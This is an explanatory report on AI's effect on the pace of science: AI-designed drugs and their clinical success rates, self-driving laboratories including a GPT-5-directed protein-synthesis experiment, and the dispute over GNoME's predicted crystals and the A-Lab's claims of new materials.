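A better comparison came out in May 2026 from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that sells data and trial services to the drug industry. The institute compared small companies' AI-enabled programs with programs at similar companies that had not used AI (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programs passed Phase I, substantially more than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programs had reached the end of Phase III to compare. This sample was also small, because IQVIA included only programs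 whose use of AI it could verify. Success rates for the industry as a whole had not changed from the year before.

An equal Phase II success rate is encouraging because it suggests that the extra drugs that passed Phase I were about as good as the others. If AI had only helped weak drugs pass Phase I, a larger share should have failed in Phase II.

### Good molecules and wrong hypotheses

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, attributes the gap between the phases to what each one tests. Phase I mostly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule, how long it stays in the blood and whether it causes harm. Chemists have measured such properties for many thousands of compounds, so a model has plenty of data to learn from. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. A molecule can block its target as its designers intended and still have no effect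 on the disease, because the target matters less than they thought.

Data on that second question are much scarcer. A company has to run a trial in patients to learn whether it chose the right target, and even then a failure may be hard to interpret, because the dose or the choice of patients might have been wrong instead. Under Hassabis's conditions, drug design has enough data to predict how a molecule behaves but not whether it will cure patients.

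Several failures fit this account. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, the British company Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had limited effect. Improving Exscientia's molecule would not have solved that problem. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also lists a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI but that never got beyond an early trial.

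But the Phase I advantage may come more from the choice of projects than from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and on chemistry less likely to cause safety problems. Such drugs would pass Phase I more often whoever designed them. IQVIA matched companies by type and size, which doesn't rule out this explanation, and the largest group of programs in its sample used AI-designed molecules against known targets.

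A company may also drop a drug that has passed Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* gives the example of DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter human trials. Its developers found it quickly, and it had a good safety profile, but they dropped it after Phase I. The review notes that such decisions can depend on competitors and business strategy as well as on the molecule.

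### What the gains are worth

Suppose AI raises the Phase I pass rate from 50% to 85% and leaves the later pass rates unchanged. If 33% of the remaining drugs pass Phase II and 27.5% of those pass Phase III, the number of successful drugs per 100 candidates rises from 4.5 to 7.7. That is 1.7 times as many (0.85/0.50), whatever the later pass rates are. If the Phase I rate without AI is 70%, as in the FDA's figures, AI yields only 1.2 times as many.

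The saving in money is smaller, because later trials cost much more than Phase I. Each successful drug still requires about 11 Phase II trials and 3.6 Phase III trials on average. Raising the Phase II success rate from 33% to 66% would double the number of successful drugs and halve the number of Phase II trials needed for each. A model that could distinguish good targets from bad ones would therefore be worth more than one that designs safer molecules.

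Cutting three years from the discovery stage of a twelve-year drug program shortens the program to nine years, a speed-up of 12/9, or 1.33. If discovery originally took four years, removing it completely would give a speed-up of only 1.5, the limit under Amdahl's law. Because companies run many programs in parallel, shortening each one by three years brings every drug forward by that much, but it raises the number of drugs per year only if companies use the freed staff and money to start more programs and can pay for the extra trials.

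### Rentosertib

Insilico's drug rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find the right target as well as the right molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and eventually kills. Existing drugs slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it. Insilico's software ranked possible targets using biological data and text from papers and grant applications, and an enzyme called TNIK came first. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but nobody had tested a drug against it for fibrosis. Insilico then used generative AI to design rentosertib, which blocks TNIK.

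The company chose its candidate about 18 months after it began looking for a target, and human testing began after 30 months. That is between six months and three and a half years faster than the usual three to six years.

In the Phase IIa trial, doctors at 22 sites in China treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving what. The main measure of lung function was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (95% confidence interval: a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6) and rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval: a gain of 10.9 to 185.9).

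The result is promising but far from conclusive. The difference between the two groups, roughly calculated from these intervals, is 119 mL, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to almost 250 mL. Insilico also emphasizes the best of three doses, which makes a good result by chance more likely. The measurements are noisy too. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, and an error of that size in one patient would shift the average of a 17-person group by about 35 mL. Insilico therefore repeated the analysis without those two patients.

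On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 centers in China will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029. The first patients entered Phase IIa in June 2023, so Phases II and III together will take more than six years, compared with 30 months for everything before the first human trial.

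Insilico calls this the world's first Phase III trial of a generative AI drug. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as a generative AI drug, since Generate Biomedicines had already begun Phase III trials of an asthma antibody in January 2026, and it describes that antibody as optimized with AI.

### Zasocitinib and the AI label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The startup Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 and sold it to the Japanese company Takeda in December 2022 for $4 billion in guaranteed cash, as BioPharma Dive reported. In two Phase III trials, 69–71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared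 with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA is giving the application a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Journalists often present Takeda's psoriasis pill as an AI drug, as in Reuters' *Takeda’s AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025). Nimbus is more cautious. Peter Tummino, its president of research and development, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not describe a compound from 2020 as the first approved AI drug. The company assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of machine learning and physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule should bind.

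There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug "AI-designed", so approval of zasocitinib in March would show little about AI in general. The drug is good evidence that computation can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target. Sotyktu's success had already shown that blocking this target, an enzyme called TYK2, helps people with psoriasis, so zasocitinib avoided much of the biological risk that rentosertib faces. Even so, it will have taken about seven years to get from compound to approval decision.

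### More experiments, fewer drugs per dollar

The drug industry has made large gains in early research before without a matching rise in new medicines. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady growth in the power of computer chips) with "Moore" spelled backward. Over the same decades, reading DNA, making new molecules and testing them against proteins all became far cheaper. Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes for the decline, including tougher regulators, the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs, and companies' excessive faith in screening huge numbers of molecules. The decline leveled off around 2010, before AI-designed drugs reached patients.

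At Recursion, a company in Salt Lake City, robots expose human cells to drugs or switch off their genes, cameras photograph the cells, and neural networks look for drugs that make diseased cells resemble healthy ones. The company has said it can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, but its pipeline has not grown nearly as fast. REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, showed limited efficacy in patients. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes this as one reason the company restructured its pipeline. Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

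REC-994 came from a much smaller academic screen that led to the company's founding, so it is not a fair test of the whole platform. But its failure illustrates a weakness of high throughput. Each experiment measures how cells look in a dish, which may be a poor guide to how patients will feel. Scannell and Jim Bosley modeled this trade-off in 2016 and found that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and results in patients by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

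### Could AI shorten the trials too?

People who expect more from AI reply that companies have so far used it mainly on the easiest part of the process, and that it could also help choose better targets, diseases and patients, and design better trials. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease, so information about targets can raise success rates a great deal. It is unclear whether AI can supply more of this information, and rentosertib's Phase III trial will be one of the first serious tests.

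Finding a new use for an existing drug can save much more time, because the drug already has a safety record. In February 2020, researchers using BenevolentAI's software proposed baricitinib, an approved arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The FDA authorized emergency use nine months later and gave full approval in 2022. Few programs can follow this route, since it requires an existing drug that happens to work against the new disease. The pandemic also made recruitment and review unusually fast.

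Trials could be much smaller if they enrolled only patients the drug is likely to help. If a drug helps only a quarter of patients, its average effect in a mixed group is a quarter as large as in those who benefit. The number of patients needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the mixed trial needs about 16 times as many people as one that enrolled only those who benefit. Identifying these patients in advance is difficult. In the rentosertib trial, blood levels of a collagen-related protein fell most in patients whose lungs improved. Insilico hopes to use the protein to predict who will respond, but the trial linked improvement to a change during treatment, which doctors cannot measure before enrollment.

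AI can also reduce the number of patients through statistics. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each participant would do on a placebo, and the analysis corrects for that prediction, which removes some of the random variation. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is ρ, the trial needs a fraction

$$1-\rho^2$$

of the original number of patients. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter. The European Medicines Agency accepted a version of this method from the company Unlearn in 2022.

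None of this has yet shortened trials across the industry. Roland reports that total development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer and companies left longer gaps between them. Slow enrollment was an important cause of the longer trials. Smaller trials would be faster to enroll, but they wouldn't shorten the time it takes to see whether a treatment works. With a correlation of 0.5, the rentosertib trial could enroll 240 patients instead of 320, but each patient would still have to take the drug for a year.

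## Self-driving laboratories and the pace of physical experiments

Clinical trials have to wait for patients to respond, but many experiments in chemistry and biology take only hours or days, and robots can run them overnight. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments. Such a laboratory can speed up research by running more experiments per day and by getting more information from each one. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) treats these two improvements separately.

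### The closed loop

Suppose chemists want the highest possible yield from a reaction and can vary its temperature, its duration and the amounts of its ingredients. The laboratory repeats five steps:

1. Software fits a model to the results so far. For any untested set of conditions x, the model gives a predicted yield μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near conditions already tested and large far from them.
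2. A rule called an acquisition function scores the possible experiments, and the software picks the one with the highest score.
3. Robots mix the ingredients and run the reaction.
4. Instruments measure the yield.
5. The software adds the result to its data, refits the model and starts again, until the budget runs out or the yield stops improving.

This way of choosing experiments is called Bayesian optimization, and Lee and colleagues describe it as the most widely adopted method in self-driving laboratories. One common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment should beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this is

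$$\text{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma(x)}$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve and φ is its height.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. For conditions close to ones already tested, the model predicts 72% with an uncertainty of 1 point. For unfamiliar conditions, it predicts 65% with an uncertainty of 15. The expected improvement is about 2.0 points for the first and 3.8 for the second, so the laboratory tries the unfamiliar conditions, even though they will probably give less than 70%. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a fuller rule, which adds a reward for the information the experiment would add to the model and subtracts penalties for cost and risk.

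Closed loops are older than the current wave of AI. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and colleagues reported on Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied yeast. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to guess which genes produce certain enzymes, then designed experiments on mutant strains to test the guesses. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 that had no previous evidence. The team confirmed some of these conclusions by hand. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, but each one lasted up to five days because yeast needs time to grow. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) reports that Adam's successor Eve, from 2015, looked for drugs and found an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria.

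### How many experiments the loop saves

Researchers measure the benefit of choosing experiments well by comparing two searches, one guided by the software and one by a reference method such as random sampling. The acceleration factor (AF) compares how many experiments each search needs to reach the same result. The enhancement factor (EF) compares the best results of the two searches after the same number of experiments, n:

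$$\text{AF} = \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{guided}}}, \qquad \text{EF} = \frac{y_{\text{guided}}(n)}{y_{\text{reference}}(n)}$$

If random sampling takes 120 experiments to reach an 80% yield and the guided search takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. If random sampling has reached 64% after 20 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 80/64, or 1.25.

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 such comparisons from 42 studies. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tended to be larger when the search had more dimensions, meaning more conditions to vary. This makes sense because random sampling covers large spaces poorly, and six conditions with ten settings each already give a million combinations.

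The enhancement factor peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, so a search over four conditions gains the most over random sampling after about 40 to 80 experiments. Before that, the model has little data to learn from. Later, random sampling starts to catch up, because the order of the experiments matters less once a search has covered much of the space.

Most of the studies compared their methods with random sampling, but chemists don't choose experiments at random. In one simulated search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimization needed ten, an acceleration of only 1.3. Another study compared an optimizer with 50 expert chemists on a problem with ten dimensions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimizer had overtaken them by the 15th. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments,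 and none of the chemists found them.

The acceleration factor also depends on the choice of target. In one search for tough 3D structures, it was 18 when the target was the best result of the reference search and 56 when the target was the best result of the guided search. Only about 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues examined reported a benchmark, and teams with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish one.

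Even a reliable acceleration factor measures the reduction in experiments, not the time to a usable discovery. Suppose a random search would take 360 experiments and a guided search 60, at one experiment a day. The guided search saves 300 days. But if engineers spend 300 days building and debugging the laboratory, the first project finishes no sooner. Adesiji and colleagues point out that benchmarks often leave out this preparation, which is worthwhile only if the laboratory runs many projects. The winning material may also need further tests and a way to make it in quantity, and the factor doesn't include the time for either.

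### What sets the clock

Choosing experiments better doesn't make any single experiment shorter. Chemical reactions, cell growth and the curing of coatings all take time. The simplest remedy is to run many experiments at once. In one experiment in *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), robots ran 96 small reactions together for eight hours at 60 °C. But because the reactions ran at the same time, none of the results could guide the choice of the others.

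Flow chemistry can remove some of the waiting. Pumps push the ingredients through a narrow heated channel, where they react as they flow, and slower pumping gives them longer to react. Laboratories usually set one flow rate, wait until the output is steady and then measure it. In *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University said this could mean waiting 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement of a ten-minute reaction.

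Abolhasani's team slows the pumps gradually and takes a reading every half second. Software works out how long the liquid in each reading has been reacting and what a steady experiment of that length would have shown. The team's 2025 paper, *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, reports a test on quantum dots, tiny crystals whose color depends on how they form. A 20-minute run with changing flow covered every reaction time from 1 to 8.5 minutes. A conventional experiment would have taken 18.6 minutes and used almost as much material to test a single reaction time of 4.65 minutes. The continuous readings were less accurate, with a typical error of about 4 nanometers in the wavelength of the emitted light, or less than 5% of the range.

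NC State's *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports that the method collects at least ten times more data in the same period. Progress doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to the data, and AIChE reports that exploration became at least three times faster. One likely reason for the difference is that readings from the same run contain overlapping information. In the runs that supplied the model's first data, only the reaction time changed, while the temperature and the proportions of the ingredients stayed fixed. The method also requires a property that a sensor can measure as the liquid flows past, and it helps little with reactions that take days.

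Surrogate models can help with some slow or expensive tests. A laboratory can train a model to predict an expensive high-resolution measurement from a cheap low-resolution one, and make the expensive measurement only when the prediction is uncertain. But scientists still need real measurements to check where the model is reliable, and a surrogate has no ten-year aging data to learn from if nobody has observed the material for that long.

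Other delays come from how laboratories operate. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes experiments that wait in line for shared instruments, machines that need to warm up, and fixed pauses much longer than the samples require. Laboratories also repeat the same calibration and washing steps for nearly identical experiments. Better scheduling could recover much of this time, whereas running more samples in parallel can lengthen the wait for instruments.

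At the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt work overnight until a graduate student logs in to fix it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). A laboratory's top speed is therefore a poor guide to its actual pace unless its reliability is also known. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (2024) recommends that teams report how long their system can run both with and without human help.

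Running more experiments also uses more supplies, and neither flow chemistry nor a surrogate can provide a chemical that is out of stock.

### Preparing an experiment for robots

Before software can choose experiments, scientists need a test that robots can run many times without spoiling the samples. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Argonne National Laboratory for solvents in which the charged molecules of a flow battery would last longer. The team found that developing a suitable test was harder than building the model. Air destroys the charged molecules, and the best solvents take the longest to test because the molecules decay so slowly in them.

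The team tried four ways of measuring the decay:

- Electron paramagnetic resonance detects the charged molecules directly and gives reliable lifetimes. But people had to prepare and seal each sample by hand, and 15 combinations took four months of instrument time.
- Nuclear magnetic resonance tracks the products of the decay. A robot could load the tubes, but the team struggled to follow more than ten samples at once, and the signals were too ambiguous to interpret without people.
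- Gas chromatography separates the products and measures each one. It took 15 minutes per sample, and air leaked in where the needle had pierced the seal.
- A plate reader measures how the colored solutions fade. It gives less chemical detail but can follow up to 384 samples side by side.

The team chose the plate reader, though it had its own problems. Air seeped through the seals, so the team moved the work into a nitrogen-filled glovebox. Some of the battery solvents dissolved the plastic plates, most of which are made for biology, where samples are mostly water. Condensation on the seals distorted the light. After the team solved or worked around these problems, two readers could process 768 samples a week.

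The machine-learning model contributed much less than the switch from the first method to plate readers, which took the team from about one sample a week to hundreds, although the tests were not equivalent. The model's acceleration factor was only 2 to 3 against a well-designed random search, because changing one atom can alter a molecule's behavior in ways that are hard to predict.

The supply of chemicals ultimately limited the pace of the study. It involved about 150 chemicals, and the team had to buy more than half of them, often from small vendors, and remove the dissolved air from them by hand. The acceleration factor fell as the team used up the promising candidates. The team stopped while still making occasional discoveries because each new one took too much effort.

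AI may eventually do more of this preparation. Bai and colleagues built a system in which AI agents write the controls for laboratory equipment and develop the robots' skills, first in simulation and then on real machines. The system assembled the 19 robotic stages of the 96-reaction experiment, while people set the goals and approved the plans. The team has not yet tested whether reusing these skills reduces the engineering work for later experiments.

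### GPT-5 and the cost of making protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested a language model in place of Bayesian optimization. They used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-up cells) instead of in living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues from the two companies, describes the experiment.

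GPT-5 designed plates that each held four copies of 78 recipes. Software checked that Ginkgo's robots could carry out each design, the robots ran it, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. There were six rounds over six months. The companies tested 36,000 recipes in all, 29,527 of them in the six rounds. Only two of the 480 plates in those rounds had serious design errors.

The best recipe made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues achieved in 2025. The mixture cost about 23% less per liter and produced 27% more protein. These figures come from reactions that staff set up by hand in small tubes, because reactions in tubes get more oxygen and produce much more protein than those in the robots' plates. Smith and colleagues took the baseline from Olsen's published figures, so differences between the two laboratories could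 explain part of the improvement.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the baseline's cost, and all six of the best recipes used the same smaller amounts of both, as the laboratory's standard protocol specified. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with less. Before the fourth round, the staff improved the lysate and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and Olsen's paper. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because they were all made at once. The companies also didn't run a parallel search with random sampling or Bayesian optimization, so the experiment doesn't provide an acceleration factor.

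People wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought the extra chemicals that GPT-5 suggested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one synthesis system. When the team tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, but only six were abundant enough to detect by a standard method.

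The reactions account for little of the six months. Each usually took 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so six rounds would have taken about a week if all the plates in a round had run at once. The rest of the time went on things such as running the plates in turn, preparing materials and improving the process between rounds.

### Throughput or ideas

OpenAI claims in its announcement that in much of the life sciences "the bottleneck is iteration", and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, told Scientific American that most of the important work in science happens in the physical world. Both companies benefit if customers agree, since Ginkgo sells laboratory automation and OpenAI sells the models that can direct it.

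Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the startup Lila Sciences, told the same magazine that intelligence, not throughput, limits most Nobel-level discoveries. Beam argues that most of the biology prizes went to people who connected previously separate areas of the field, while brute force merely produces a slightly better drug. Lila also has an interest in this view, because it is building AI for scientific reasoning. Nobel Prizes are also a selective sample, since much useful research consists of the small improvements that Beam sets aside.

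The Argonne search gives Beam some support. Running more experiments helped until the promising chemicals ran out, and Robertson and colleagues concluded that going further would take a new method. The GPT-5 experiment gives weaker support. The sharp improvement came in the fourth round, which had better materials and more information but only 48 plates, compared with 146 in the first and largest round.

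Faster experiments may lead to better ideas as well as more data. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that researchers who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while those who get quick answers ask different questions. He was drawing on his experience running a robotic laboratory, not on a controlled comparison.

If AI makes good ideas plentiful, physical experiments could become the tighter limit even on the discoveries Beam has in mind. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes this argument about accelerators and telescopes, which can run for only so many hours no matter how many hypotheses scientists want to test.

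## Predicted materials and the A-Lab dispute

On November 29, 2023, *Nature* published two papers about using AI to find new materials. In one, Google DeepMind predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. In the other, the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon argued that many of the predictions were small variations on known compounds, and that none of the 41 was new. The Berkeley team corrected its paper in January 2026.

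Much of the dispute is about the difference between a stable material, a makeable one and a useful one. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. It is makeable if someone has a recipe that produces it, and useful if it does some job well enough at an acceptable cost. Calculations can support a claim that a compound is stable, but only a synthesis can show that it is makeable, and showing that it is useful takes measurements and often years of engineering.

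### How software predicts a stable crystal

The software needs a structure to test, so it usually takes a known crystal and swaps some of its elements for similar ones. It then calculates the energy of the result with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. Finally, it compares this energy with that of the best mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms:

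$$E_d = E_{\text{candidate}} - E_{\text{best mixture}}$$

If the difference is negative, the candidate is predicted to be stable. Chemists say a compound is on the convex hull if no mixture has lower energy, and they rank candidates by their distance from the hull.

Suppose element A has an energy of 0 and the known compound AB has an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. A mixture of A and AB with three A atoms for every B atom has half its atoms in each, so its energy is −200 meV per atom. A candidate A₃B at −230 is 30 meV below that and joins the hull. If someone later finds a compound A₂B at −330, a mixture of A and A₂B with the same ratio of atoms reaches −247.5, which puts A₃B 17.5 meV above the hull. It may still be possible to make A₃B. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite, but it lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange.

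### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

DFT is too slow to run on every possible crystal. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) describes GNoME, Google DeepMind's neural network for estimating energies quickly. The team generated more than a billion candidates, partly by replacing only some of the atoms of an element. They used GNoME to select the most promising, calculated the energies of those with DFT, and trained the next version on the results. The share of selected structures that turned out to be stable rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% after six rounds.

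The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier databases. Many competed with each other, as A₂B and A₃B do above, so 381,000 remained on the updated hull. Researchers had previously found about 48,000 stable crystals, and Merchant and colleagues described the result as a tenfold expansion of known stable materials.

Their best experimental evidence was that 736 of the structures matched crystals that other laboratories had made independently. This supports the claim that GNoME can find makeable compounds. But 736 is about 0.2% of the list, and the other laboratories had found those compounds without GNoME. Merchant and colleagues themselves listed synthesizability among the open problems.

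In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found scant evidence that any entry in the database of stable structures was at once new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and traced each to a known structure type. The sample was small, and even if a quarter of the entries had completely new structures, ten random picks would miss them all about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the database to contain some strikingly new compounds but had yet to find one.

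Some entries were impractical for simpler reasons. About 11% contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Others had chemically implausible formulas, such as one with 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms.

The most common problem was that the predictions missed disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same set of positions at random, which chemists call disorder. DFT calculations usually work on a small repeating block of atoms and have to put a particular element at each position, so they produce ordered crystals. One GNoME entry, for example, gives terbium and samarium separate positions, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a real crystal they would almost certainly mix, and the result would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

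Heat makes mixing more likely, but the calculations describe crystals at absolute zero. If two elements share a set of positions equally, ideal random mixing lowers the free energy by

$$kT \ln 2$$

per atom on those positions, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. In MgTi₂NiO₆, one of the A-Lab's targets, magnesium and nickel make up two of every ten atoms, so mixing is worth about 15 meV per atom of the compound. The ordered version has to be better by more than that to form in a furnace. GNoME's typical prediction error was 11 meV per atom, so a correction of this size can easily change the answer.

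Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the approach was sound, because the overall compositions were credible. But they objected to calling the listed compounds materials. They reserved that word for compounds that had shown some useful function, and none of these had yet. The paper did identify 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri doubted that the suggested compositions would withstand a battery's voltage.

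### The A-Lab's 17 days

The A-Lab was built to make predicted compounds quickly. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues chose 58 targets for it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). They took the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. All were on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. The database marked them as theoretical, which the team took to mean they were not in the ICSD, the main archive of measured inorganic crystals.

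For each target, the laboratory worked through these steps:

1. A model trained on published recipes chose starting powders by analogy with similar compounds, and another model chose a temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, then heated them in a furnace for four hours.
3. Robots ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays.
4. A neural network identified the compounds in the sample from the X-ray pattern, and another program estimated how much of each there was.
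5. If the target made up less than half of the product, software used the results to choose another recipe.

X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, so a powder produces a pattern of peaks. To check an identification, chemists adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement. The check is difficult when a sample contains several compounds with overlapping peaks, or when two different crystals have almost the same pattern.

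By the laboratory's own assessment, it made 41 of the 58 targets (71%). Staff made two more by regrinding one sample and heating another to a higher temperature.

### What the critics found

Soon after the paper came out, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized its analysis on X. According to Chemistry World, Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted Palgrave and suggested they work together on a fuller analysis. Their team's paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers all 43 compounds and concludes that none was new.

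The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one serious error in the analysis of 35 of them. (The correction later confirmed 36 compounds as well, but not the same 36.) The errors were of two main kinds.

The first was poor identification. For 18 of the 36, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements too badly to show what was in the sample. Some fits missed strong peaks. A chemist who claims a new compound has to rule out unreacted ingredients and every known compound those ingredients might form. Leeman and colleagues often found that a mixture of known compounds explained the pattern better.

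The second error was mistaking a known disordered compound for a new ordered one, which affected 24 of the 36. Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand, is an example. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in any proportion, and chemists have studied these mixtures for decades. The Materials Project predicted a version with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak.

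The spacing of the atoms also pointed to an ordinary mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. The robots had combined the right elements in the right proportions, but the sample showed no sign of the ordering that would have made the compound new.

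In other cases, X-rays could not show whether a crystal was ordered. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and an ordered crystal produces much the same pattern as a disordered one. The A-Lab reported an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony whose pattern was nearly identical to that of a disordered compound described in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues argued that, without evidence of order, the known compound is the better explanation.

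Three of the 36 materials were correctly identified but were already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. For eight, the published analysis replaced the predicted structure with a different one, usually a known disordered version, without noting the change.

### The correction

In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They had also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked this work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The total fell from 41 to 40 because they removed one compound that had accidentally been in the training data.

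| | 2023 paper | Removed | Reclassified | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 41 | 1 | −4 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All targets | 58 | 1 | 0 | 57 |

The success rate is now 63%. The corrected paper's title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer contains the word "novel".

The explanation of "new" is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which said that, to the team's knowledge, no one had reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. In the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound for 44 of the 57 targets.

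The 36 confirmed successes conflict only partly with the critics' analysis, because the corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version of it. Under that rule, a known disordered compound can be a successful synthesis without being a discovery. The two teams still disagree about some of the poor fits. Szymanski and colleagues say that, in all 36 cases, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. They had the original data, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive.

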